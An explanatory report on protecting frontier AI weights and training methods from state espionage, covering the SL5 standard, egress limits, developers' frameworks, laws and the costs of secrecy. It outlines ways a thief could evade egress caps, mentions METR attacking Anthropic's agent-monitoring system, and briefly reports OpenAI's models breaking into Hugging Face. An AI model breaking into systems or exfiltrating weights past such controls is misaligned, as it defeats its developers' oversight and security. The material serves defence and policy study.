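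*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) therefore focuses on buildings, chips and staff. Its first version contains 43 controls in ten families, written as additions to the US government's main catalogue of security controls. It is meant to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. The remaining requirements will build on existing government standards.

The standard requires all protected work to be done on a network with no outside connections, inside areas called Red Zones. These must meet the construction rules for rooms where American intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive material. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier to sound and radio signals, and windows are allowed only where safety codes require them. People enter through two interlocking doors, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Cameras, microphones and wireless devices are banned.

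The models are kept in Weight Enclaves, smaller isolated networks within the larger one. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run there, so a researcher cannot log in and experiment. Each enclave occupies a single site, and no network may connect two enclaves, so staff must carry models between them on encrypted media. These restrictions make it hard to train one model across several data centres, a problem the Task Force has not solved.

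Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. The standard does not specify the rate. At a hypothetical 10 kilobytes a second, a 1.56-terabyte file, the size of Kimi K3's weights, would take nearly five years to get out, even if nobody noticed the theft. The limit would not stop the theft of insights, because the kilobyte of useful methods in Dean's forecast would get out in a tenth of a second.

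A limit of 10 kilobytes a second would also restrict ordinary use. At about four bytes per token, it allows 2,500 tokens a second, enough to serve 50 customers at 50 tokens a second each. The standard assumes that a model is much larger than the output it has to send. It suggests saving capacity by removing the model's hidden reasoning before answers leave the enclave, or by sending out only a plan for an experiment for a weaker model outside to carry out.

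AI chips in an enclave also need changes. Each chip must prevent its host computer from reading its memory, prove its identity to other chips and encrypt what it sends them. Manufacturers must build in these features before they finalise a design, which is one reason for the long lead time. The general approach, called confidential computing, protects data even from whoever controls the rest of the machine. Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, notes that the report strongly recommended this approach for models that need SL4 or SL5.

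Staff fall into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the American security clearance form, and the company repeats the screening every 13 to 18 months. People at the third level must report foreign contacts, those at the fourth must give notice of travel, and those at the fifth, who look after the weights, accept restrictions on later jobs, though California might not enforce some of these. The levels depend on access to protected models and security-critical systems, so a researcher who knows a valuable method but never handles weights could be at a low level.

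The Task Force concedes that private companies can do only limited vetting of people and may need the government's help. It also concedes that nobody can yet reliably detect training data or prompts designed to corrupt a model. The standard still requires companies to screen incoming data and isolate whatever fails, but a skilled state could probably get something through.

American government guidance is much less ambitious so far. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a July draft from the US standards agency, examines the threats and security gaps in AI data centres and gives only basic recommendations.

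### Secure data centres and a national effort

A data centre that only runs finished models is easier to isolate than one where researchers develop them. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 facility of this kind. The design separates the system into parts and connects them with data diodes, whose hardware lets information travel in only one direction, so questions and answers need separate paths. An outgoing link could still carry stolen data, so the design also relies on mathematically verified rules for exchanges between the parts.

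According to RAND, engineers can build such a centre now with proven technology, but its software would be fixed, its connections would be limited and few people could enter. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use. The centre could protect the methods contained in a finished model and its software, but not what the model's developers remember or discuss elsewhere.

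An earlier presentation, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), explains why designers might accept such limits. Comer and Young began with the losses they wanted to prevent and removed every process and feature the centre could do without. The result was a special-purpose facility that has no networking, tolerates delays and keeps very few staff on site. They compare it to a factory, and argue that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre brings only limited improvement.

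Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report on weights, wants the US government to go further. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme covering software, hardware, staff, buildings and shared services such as threat intelligence. The government would first study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible, then pay for small pilots that run models but do not train them from scratch. Full-scale centres would follow, costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and operate them with companies, as it does with some of its national laboratories.

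That is far more than the $1 billion that RAND allows for a single OC5 operation, though much of the money would presumably buy computing capacity that developers need anyway. The programme would make SL5 an option without requiring anyone to use it. Nevo argues that this would not by itself slow AI development, but SL5 rules would certainly affect the work of staff who later had to follow them.

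Nevo says no existing facility or plan allows full use of frontier AI while defending it against a top-priority state operation. RAND's inference centre is consistent with this, because its defence depends on giving up much of that use. Time may also be short. The Institute for Security and Technology expects that, on the current path, AI will probably automate AI research before any developer reaches SL5. RAND warned in 2024 that adequate security would require far more investment than developers were on course to make.

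### Whether any security is "state-proof"

Some supporters of SL5 call it "state-proof" security, but sceptics reply that no security is. If a state valued a model as highly as its own survival, they argue, no set of measures would keep the model safe for two years. They also doubt that a company could protect a file in daily use against a much smaller effort that was only a top priority for the state's spies. In their view, RAND's lists omit some standard spying techniques, and even a perfectly enforced security policy does not protect against a method of attack it overlooks.

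Defenders of the term "state-proof" use it in a narrower sense, for a system whose weights a state would have an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing to steal within two years, even if the theft ranked among its three most important hacking operations of the year. They regard this as roughly equivalent to SL5.

If the risk stayed constant, an 85 per cent chance of preventing theft for two years would fall to 44 per cent over ten. If three states tried independently, the chance of stopping all of them for two years would be 61 per cent. Two years of protection is still useful because, if compute requirements keep halving every eight months, the leader would by then need only an eighth of the compute to match the stolen model. The 85 per cent figure applies to weights and would be much harder to justify for insights.

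Testing could more easily disprove a developer's claim to be secure than confirm it. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command attack important AI systems using unknown software flaws, break-ins and deception. If a developer withstood all 20 exercises over five years, that would show with 95 per cent confidence only that such an attack succeeds less than about 14 per cent of the time. A real operation could also last for years and use methods that the American agencies do not know.

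Sceptics also predict that companies will reject the isolation and supply chain requirements, adopt something weaker and call it equivalent. The SL5 standard leaves some room for this because it lets a company's own security officer certify its buildings. The Task Force lists as an open question whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

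## What developers and governments have put in place

AI developers describe their security mainly in safety frameworks, documents setting out how a company plans to manage the most serious risks from its models. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and note that most such measures are still voluntary. The practice spread after a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies agreed, among other things, to invest in protecting "proprietary and unreleased model weights" against hackers and insiders. The agreement did not mention training methods, and most frameworks written since have also focused on weights.

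### Which attackers Anthropic plans for

Anthropic publishes an unusually detailed account of its defences. It released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under a stricter set of rules called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the standard as a way to make the model harder to misuse and its weights harder to steal. ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard and differs from RAND's SL3. Anthropic said it used more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers.

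*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blog's summary of a company document, lists ten of Anthropic's security controls. Two people must approve any access to model weights, so a spy service that recruits one employee would need a second. People with powerful cloud accounts must log in again every hour, which limits how long a stolen session works. Staff computers run only approved programs. This should stop unknown malware, though perhaps not malicious code hidden in a package the company already trusts. Anthropic removed its caveats about six of the ten controls from the public version of the document and did not say which six.

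Anthropic's policy in force in 2025 listed the attackers that ASL-3 should stop. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical online post, quotes the list: hacktivists, criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad techniques rather than attacks designed for one target.

Eight days before it announced the new protections, Anthropic narrowed the range of threats they were meant to cover. The earlier text had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the policy's change history (Anthropic, 2026). The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and everyone compromised by a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, but an engineer recruited or blackmailed by an intelligence service is among the threats that worried RAND's experts most. Anthropic does not claim that its controls would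 catch such a person, though they might.

According to rud.is, in August 2026 Anthropic still put sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with states that combine several unknown software flaws in a new attack. It said no frontier developer could currently stop such attackers. This excludes most operations in RAND's OC4 and OC5 categories. Anthropic also expects the problem to get worse, because it is adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and because stealing the weights becomes more attractive as it makes distillation harder.

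### What Anthropic promises for more capable models

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

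The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) only recommends that the industry adopt security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic itself promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, and to fund ambitious security research before its models can automate AI research. It argues that if one developer paused development to improve its security while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace of development.

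In its safety roadmap, Anthropic (2026) says that its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. But its target date for a broad hardening of its internal systems is 1 July 2027, and it aims to complete only "a strong majority" of the planned improvements by then. The company could therefore have a model for which it recommends SL4 months before it finishes this work. Anthropic also says it cannot promise any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

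Anthropic has started to test stronger isolation. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments and was running real workloads in them to measure how much the isolation reduced productivity. It had not focused on the physical security such a facility would need. It plans to run some finished models in isolated environments in the near future.

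### Whether Anthropic protects methods

Anthropic's public commitments are mostly about weights, but some of its controls also cover know-how. In October 2024 it published a non-binding plan for ASL-3, parts of which were already in place. The plan would restrict access to training techniques and settings through clearance levels and compartments. It also included monitoring of who opens valuable intellectual property, regular sweeps of offices for listening devices, and fake model weights as bait for intruders.

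In February 2026 Anthropic considered a project to identify its "most valuable algorithmic IP" and protect it further. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) shows that the company chose two other projects instead. One was the isolated environment, which could protect methods as well as weights. The other was a way to check that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights, which guards against secret changes to the model rather than theft. Anthropic may have continued the work on methods elsewhere. Still, the proposal suggests that the company did not yet have a complete list of the methods most worth protecting, which it would need before compartmentalizing them.

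Another goal, due in January 2027, is to keep central records of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Such searches might catch an employee who copies documents for months, as Linwei Ding did at Google.

### How limits on outgoing data work

Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights, a measure also included in the SL5 standard. The company calls this egress bandwidth control and described its first version, in 2025, as preliminary.

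Before a company can limit how fast data leaves the systems that hold its model weights, it has to learn what normally leaves them and why, so that it can recognise unusual traffic. Once the limit is in place, copying the weights quickly produces a large, unusual flow that the security system can detect and block, while copying them slowly enough to blend in takes much longer, and the thief may make a mistake in that time. The limit works even if the intruder has already taken over much of the network.

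The table shows a hypothetical example. The normal connection carries 10 gigabits a second, and the company caps outgoing data at one megabyte a second. A cautious thief uses only 5 per cent of that cap.

| What the thief copies | No limit | At the full cap | At 5 per cent of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights (1.5 terabytes) | 20 minutes | 17 days | 11 months |
| Code repositories (5 gigabytes) | 4 seconds | 83 minutes | 28 hours |
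| A short note on a training method (10 kilobytes) | Instantly | A hundredth of a second | A fifth of a second |

The cap turns a theft of weights that would take minutes into a long operation. The repositories are as large as the attackers said Mistral's were, and the cap would delay their theft by a day at most. It would not delay theft of the note.

A thief could get around the limit in several ways. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size, with some loss of quality, would cut the time needed to steal them from 11 months to about three. An intruder could also send pieces through several exits, or disguise the theft as one of the large transfers a developer makes when it moves a model to another data centre. Someone with physical access could take a disk out of the building. The company therefore needs to measure total traffic across all exits and control both large transfers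 and physical access to the hardware.

The limit usually does not apply to a short idea, because copies of it are already outside the data centre. Copies of weights can be outside it too. In *Security*, a talk to AI safety researchers, Thiergart (2025) said that some developers still kept weights on researchers' own machines, which the limit would not cover.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI

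The other leading American developers also make their strongest written promises about models rather than methods. Companies revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each version.

| Company | Framework | Attackers it names | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | No fixed class; the company must model the threats it faces | Models with abilities it rates "High" or above |
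| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Those matching RAND's SL2 to SL4, depending on the model's abilities | Model weights |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | No fixed class | Models it considers high or critical risks |
| SpaceXAI, then called xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Motivated attackers who do not work for a state | "Critical model information" |

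Google DeepMind's framework is the only one of the four built around RAND's scale. It recommends SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons, SL3 for those that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind says one company's precautions achieve much less if others do not take them. Meta's framework says protection for its most dangerous models should go as far as technically feasible and commercially practicable, which lets cost limit security. SpaceXAI's wording could cover some technical know-how, but its commitment excludes the state attackers most likely to want it.

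OpenAI's framework calls for regular outside audits, and the company's practice also goes beyond its written promises about models. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened security after DeepSeek's rise. It limited discussion of some projects to groups of staff called "tents". While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, for example, employees had to check that a colleague was in that project's tent before discussing it in a shared office. The company also kept some technology on offline computers, required fingerprints to enter certain rooms, and blocked unapproved outgoing connections.

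These measures protect know-how directly, but two incidents in 2026 exposed gaps. Hacktron's break-in showed that a single employee's account could give an intruder access to the Monorepo repository, and the recorder in the executive conference room went unnoticed for about two days.

### What outsiders have checked

Outsiders have examined the developers' documents much more closely than their defences. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for the Canadian developer Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted all the best practices in the group would have scored 54 per cent, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores.

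The scores in that assessment are more useful as evidence about accountability than about security. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and many promised to act only "as appropriate", which makes it hard for an outsider to say that they broke a promise. The scores do not show which company would be easiest to steal from, because the assessment also covers other risks and a company with good security can have a poor document. They also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

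No public audit has rated any developer on RAND's scale. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, gave a personal estimate that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that the most advanced might have begun some SL4 measures, and that some were much further behind. She stressed that no company states this publicly. She knows the companies' security teams well, but she was also arguing for more investment in security. Her estimate is 18 months old and, like the scale she used, mainly concerns weights. By RAND's definitions, a developer at SL2 for weights is at most at ISL2 for methods.

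The dispute over Anthropic's cloud providers shows why outside checks matter. The critical post argued that a promise to stop corporate spies must include spies at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which compete with Anthropic and also rent it computers. Their staff can get physical access to machines that hold its weights. Someone at Anthropic replied that their personal impression was that the company was highly protected even against partners' employees with such access, but they did not know all the details of how it had vetted the partners' controls. Outsiders could not settle the question because the evidence was confidential.

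Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, and the public version leaves out so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. Reviewers would see the removed passages and publish their opinion. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints most of Anthropic's board, can also demand a review, but had not done so by August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A separate annual review checks only whether Anthropic followed its own procedures.

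In early 2026 someone from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, rud.is reports. The tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. This is much better access than outsiders usually get, but METR specialises in measuring what AI can do, which requires different skills from catching spies.

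An incident in April 2026 also tested Anthropic's defences. Contractors who labelled data for its suppliers exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, including one that was not on general release. They had access for about two weeks before Anthropic found out. It then cut them off within 90 minutes, and said that nobody had reached the weights. Despite the fast response, the slow detection is a concern because detection matters most when a thief wants something small.

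### Smaller and Chinese developers

Small developers publish much less, and some are secretive. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Safe Superintelligence asked job candidates to put their phones in a container that blocks radio signals before entering its offices. It also discouraged staff from mentioning the company on LinkedIn. These precautions cost very little and protect conversations, which suits a company whose main assets are ideas, but they do not show how well it protects its computers.

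Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of many of their models, so they have less reason to guard those files after release. They still have unpublished methods, and staff whom foreign companies and governments would like to recruit or question. None of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed came from a Chinese company, although Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments.

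Some protective measures in China reportedly limit people's travel. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. According to the report, officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information or be detained by the United States. *The Information* reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had handed their passports to DeepSeek's parent company. Both reports relied on unnamed sources and do not show how many people the limits affect.

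Travel limits keep people who know a method away from foreign intelligence officers, a risk that American frameworks mostly leave out. RAND's ISL4 also requires approval for foreign travel, but as a condition of working on particular secrets. Confiscating passports is far more intrusive, and a limit on travel to one country does not stop a foreign agent already in Beijing or someone using a stolen password.

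Since 2020, China has also required companies to get a licence before transferring certain AI algorithms abroad, including those that recommend content to individual users. The rule gives the state control over sales and other deliberate transfers, but it does not make a company's network harder to break into.

### Laws on developers' security

California and the European Union have turned parts of the voluntary frameworks into law. Their laws differ in ways that matter for espionage, and neither sets a standard for protecting training methods.

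| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Does it bind? | Yes, since January 2026 | The Act does; signing the code is voluntary |
| Whom does it cover? | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million a year | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models offered in the EU |
| What must they do about theft? | Publish how they secure unreleased weights | Secure the model and its physical infrastructure |
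| When must they report it? | If someone takes or gains access to the weights and this causes death or injury | After a serious security breach, including a theft of weights |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 requires a company to write, publish and follow a framework, but lets the company choose its level of security. A developer that promised only basic protection and delivered it would comply. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation of a company's own framework. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

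The reporting rule would miss typical espionage, because an intelligence service that copied a model's weights and used them quietly would not cause the kind of harm that triggers a report to the state. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a proposal for a broader law that would count any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not it caused harm. The authorities would then learn of more thefts, but the definition still mentions only weights. A company whose best training recipe was stolen would have nothing to report under either the existing rule or the proposal.

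The revenue threshold is reasonable for a law about dangerous models, since it spares start-ups requirements they might not be able to meet. But it also exempts a company that has valuable ideas and no product, even if a foreign government wants those ideas.

Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must state which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state. The code lists protections for unreleased model weights, such as access limits, staff checks and independent security reviews. Several of these also make it harder to steal code from the same systems. Signatories must report a serious breach within five days.

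Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the whole code. SpaceXAI, signing as xAI, accepted only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, but it must still meet the Act's requirement for adequate security and show by other means that it does. The European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

The code exempts a model from the security commitment if anyone can download the weights of a more capable one. This makes sense for weights, because a thief would gain little beyond what anyone can already download. But a developer may have tried a valuable method only on a small model, which the exemption could cover. As open-weight models improve, more models will qualify for the exemption, though the methods behind them may still be secret.

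In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that added the weights of the most powerful closed models to US export controls and set security conditions for storing them abroad. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it.

### The White House Accord and intelligence sharing

The current American approach is mostly voluntary. On 29 September 2026 companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). Reuters reported on 3 December that six of the signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, a deadline set by President Trump's AI task force. The companies are also due to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

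An outside auditor could find out things that public documents do not show, such as how many people can open the main code repository. Whether auditors will ask depends on those standards, which will not exist yet when an auditor hired in December begins work. Because the Accord is voluntary, its main sanction is embarrassment, which works only if somebody publishes the results. The six companies do not include small developers.

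Governments can also help by telling companies what their intelligence agencies know. These warnings can help against any kind of theft, including the recruitment of staff. They protect methods better than most rules do, because officials can name a particular person or front company. The joint advisory on distillation in September 2026, for example, was a public warning that listed signs companies could look for. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government promised more cooperation with developers against hackers and insiders, and a centre for sharing information about threats to AI. Leading developers have also agreed to share information with each other about threats and weaknesses through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum.

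The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted thought much more was needed. They ranked better sharing of information about threats and incidents as the second most important priority in AI security, after a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI. Joint public and private investment came sixth, and methods for auditing companies' security came seventh. The paper also calls for governments to share classified intelligence with developers and to help vet people for sensitive jobs.

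Classified warnings are difficult to use. A government agency may learn from a source abroad that a foreign service has recruited an engineer, and it may be the only one able to warn the employer. But the warning could expose the source, and the employer needs staff with security clearances to receive it and enough evidence to act fairly against the engineer. A small company may have no cleared staff, and a developer in another country depends on its own government's agencies or on what their allies choose to pass on.

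## What secrecy costs research and staff

A rule that keeps a spy from learning a method also keeps colleagues and outside experts from learning it. Critics of strict secrecy at AI developers make three claims:

1. Research depends on the open exchange of ideas and results.
2. Security controls restrict that exchange and so slow research.
3. A developer that slows down may lose more of its lead than thieves would have taken.

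Some of the specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted stressed the need for strong security and others stressed its heavy burden, but neither group generally disputed the other's point. They disagreed about whether the protection justified the burden for a particular company, which depends largely on how valuable the company's methods are.

### When controls cost more than theft

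Suppose a developer is one year ahead of a rival in methods, and strict controls would stop all theft but slow the developer's research by a fifth. The table shows its lead after five years, counted in years of research at its original pace.

| Rival's own pace of research | No controls, no spy | No controls, a spy who passes on everything | Strict controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the developer's original pace | 1 year | None | None |
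| Half that pace | 3.5 years | None | 2.5 years |

Against the faster rival, the controls shorten the developer's lead by as much as the spy would have. Against the slower one, they save 2.5 years of lead if there is a spy and lose one year if there isn't, so they increase the average lead only if the chance of a spy is above about 29 per cent. Strict secrecy therefore makes least sense against rivals that are good at research, as the leading Chinese developers are.

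The one-fifth figure is a guess, and public measurements from AI developers are lacking. The best evidence that restrictions slow research comes from medicine. In 2018 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, began asking universities about scientists who had not declared foreign support. By July 2021 the disclosed cases involved 214 scientists, and 90 per cent of the cases concerned China.

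Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, compared 35,140 American life scientists who had collaborators in China with 78,086 who had collaborators in other countries. After the investigations began, the first group's biomedical publications fell by 2.1 per cent and citations of their work by about 10 per cent, relative to the second group. The decline started in 2019, before the pandemic. In interviews, several scientists said they had become less willing to start projects with Chinese colleagues and had moved to other topics.

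The NIH investigated a few hundred people, but the loss appeared across a group of tens of thousands. However, these scientists worked in open academic research, and suspicion from a funding agency is different from restricted access to a code repository. The study supports the claim that restrictions slow research, but it doesn't measure how much they would slow an AI company.

Some secrecy rules would be hardest on small developers. ISL4 bars staff who work on sensitive methods from using AI coding assistants that send data to another company. A frontier developer can use its own model instead, but a small developer that relies on a competitor's assistant would have to switch to a model it can run itself.

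Companies can reduce the harm secrecy does by keeping secrets from outsiders while letting staff talk to each other. Los Alamos did this during the Second World War. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, wanted scientists to know only what their own tasks required. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, insisted on open discussion within the laboratory because he thought the work would go faster. It probably did, but one of the scientists there, Klaus Fuchs, was spying for the Soviet Union.

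Some AI employees want research to slow down, but security rules slow only the companies that adopt them. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for a slowdown so that safety work could catch up, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

### Research that others never see

Secrecy can also keep safety research from other developers who could have used it. Openness makes possible work such as a 2025 paper on "chain of thought", the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. The paper, written by staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other organizations, argued that developers should preserve this text because people can read it to see how a model reaches its decisions.

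*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, describes how the same subject became much harder to discuss a year later. Some developers were considering new designs that let models reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for all companies to avoid such designs. To agree on this and check that everyone complied, companies would have to tell each other something about their architectures, which are among their most closely guarded secrets.

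Defenders of secrecy can reply that most safety findings can be shared without revealing a company's best methods. Mikita Balesni, an OpenAI researcher, said he wrote a similar proposal and, after OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it, sent Greenblatt a version that left out company secrets. For commercial reasons, leading American companies had also largely stopped publishing their advances, so security rules would not be the cause of most of the loss in published research.

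ISL4 requires a review of papers, blog posts and social media profiles that might touch on sensitive methods. Reviewers have a reason to be too strict, because they may be blamed for a leak if they wrongly approve a paper, while few people will notice if they block a useful one. Limits on publishing can also drive staff away. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, gave publishing constraints as one of his reasons, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*.

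### The China Initiative

Security measures aimed at a foreign government can lead to suspicion of anyone with ties to that country. In November 2018, the US Department of Justice launched the China Initiative to stop Chinese economic espionage. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the initiative openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and prosecuted two dozen. Most of these cases concerned research integrity, especially failure to disclose ties with Chinese institutions on grant applications, rather than stolen secrets.

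In January 2021 federal agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. Prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later. Thorp (2022), editor of the *Science* journals, wrote in *The China Initiative must end* that the programme had found very little, if any, evidence of trade secrets reaching China.

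That criticism fits the academic cases better than the corporate ones. The department's list of China-related prosecutions also included the case against Xu Yanjun, the intelligence officer who sought aerospace designs. When the department ended the initiative in February 2022, Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said genuine security concerns had driven its work. But he conceded that grouping the cases under that name had created a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently.

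Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Seventy-two per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had received federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more. Yet 89 per cent of all respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science. The survey did not use a random sample, and Xie and colleagues warn that its biases probably exaggerate the harm.

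Few of them left. Publication records show more scientists moving back to China after 2018, but the number had been rising for years and remained very small relative to the number who stayed. Song-Chun Zhu, a computer scientist in Los Angeles, moved back and now heads an AI institute at Peking University. China was also offering returning scientists money and prestige, so the initiative was at most part of the reason.

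### Foreign staff at AI developers

American AI developers depend heavily on researchers from abroad. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Figures for individual companies are not public. Many of these researchers have since become citizens, so a bar on foreign nationals would exclude fewer than 70 per cent, but it could still remove many of a developer's best people. ISL5 bars developers from routinely sharing their most sensitive methods with foreign-national staff.

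A government can suddenly restrict who may use a model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. It also cut off its own foreign employees' access. The department lifted the order on 30 June.

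The case for strict rules is that ordinary vetting is not enough to counter the threat. In January 2026 eleven senators urged the Energy Department to bar Chinese citizens from its national laboratories, which had cleared about 3,200 of them in the 2024 fiscal year. ANI's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs* reports their argument that Chinese law obliges citizens to help the country's intelligence services and that Beijing intimidates people overseas. An honest researcher with family in China could therefore become a risk without choosing to, and a background check would find nothing wrong.

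Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, said he was "90% sure" that Chinese spies were already at both companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. That figure is his personal judgement, not evidence of a particular spy. He wants mandatory background checks, and perhaps hiring restrictions, like those that defence contractors already face. This recommendation does not depend on the exact figure.

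Exclusion by nationality is a crude way to find spies. Suppose 1,000 employees know a company's methods and five of them are spies, as Dean's forecast assumed. Suppose also that 300 of the employees, including four of the spies, are foreign nationals. Barring all 300 would remove four spies and 296 innocent people, and the remaining spy could still take everything. An intelligence service could then recruit citizens. A rule that used the definition of a foreign person in American export rules would not have covered Abdulrahman Alfozan, the subject of the recent arrest at OpenAI, who denies the charge. He is a lawful permanent resident, and the export rules do not count permanent residents as foreign persons.

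A ban looks less damaging if it covers only one small compartment, since the company can give most of the people it excludes other work. Just Security proposes vetting employees according to what they can reach. Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists, while people who could move model weights or disable a model's safeguards would face much closer scrutiny of their finances and foreign ties. An American rule on military technology already lets companies, in some cases, consider regular travel, business interests and continuing contacts instead of nationality alone.

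Graded vetting requires people and legal powers that companies may lack. A Californian law requires employers who commission certain background investigations to tell the candidate and offer a copy of the report. This disclosure could warn a spy. Governments can also lack the staff for vetting. Military Times' *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (2026) reports that two people were responsible for checking more than 27,000 Pentagon research awards. The Pentagon now plans to use software, but David Cattler, a former head of the agency that screens people for security clearances, warned that human analysts must still judge context and intent.

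### The dismissals at OpenAI

Confidentiality rules can also discourage staff from reporting dangers. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies wrote that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns", according to Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*. Shortly before, *Vox* had revealed that OpenAI made departing staff sign a promise not to criticise it or risk losing their shares. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed by the provision and that the company had removed it.

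A more difficult dispute began after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI let outside researchers from METR and Redwood examine its records of the break-in, and named safety researcher Tomek Korbak as their technical contact. On 1 September *The Information* reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but left less of its reasoning visible. OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak.

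Security staff asked Korbak, Balesni and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, to delete automatically. About a week later, OpenAI fired all three. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* describes the different reasons they say they heard for the firings.

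| Researcher | Reason OpenAI allegedly gave | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared company secrets |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She opened it by mistake, reported it within minutes and had already asked the company to remove her access |

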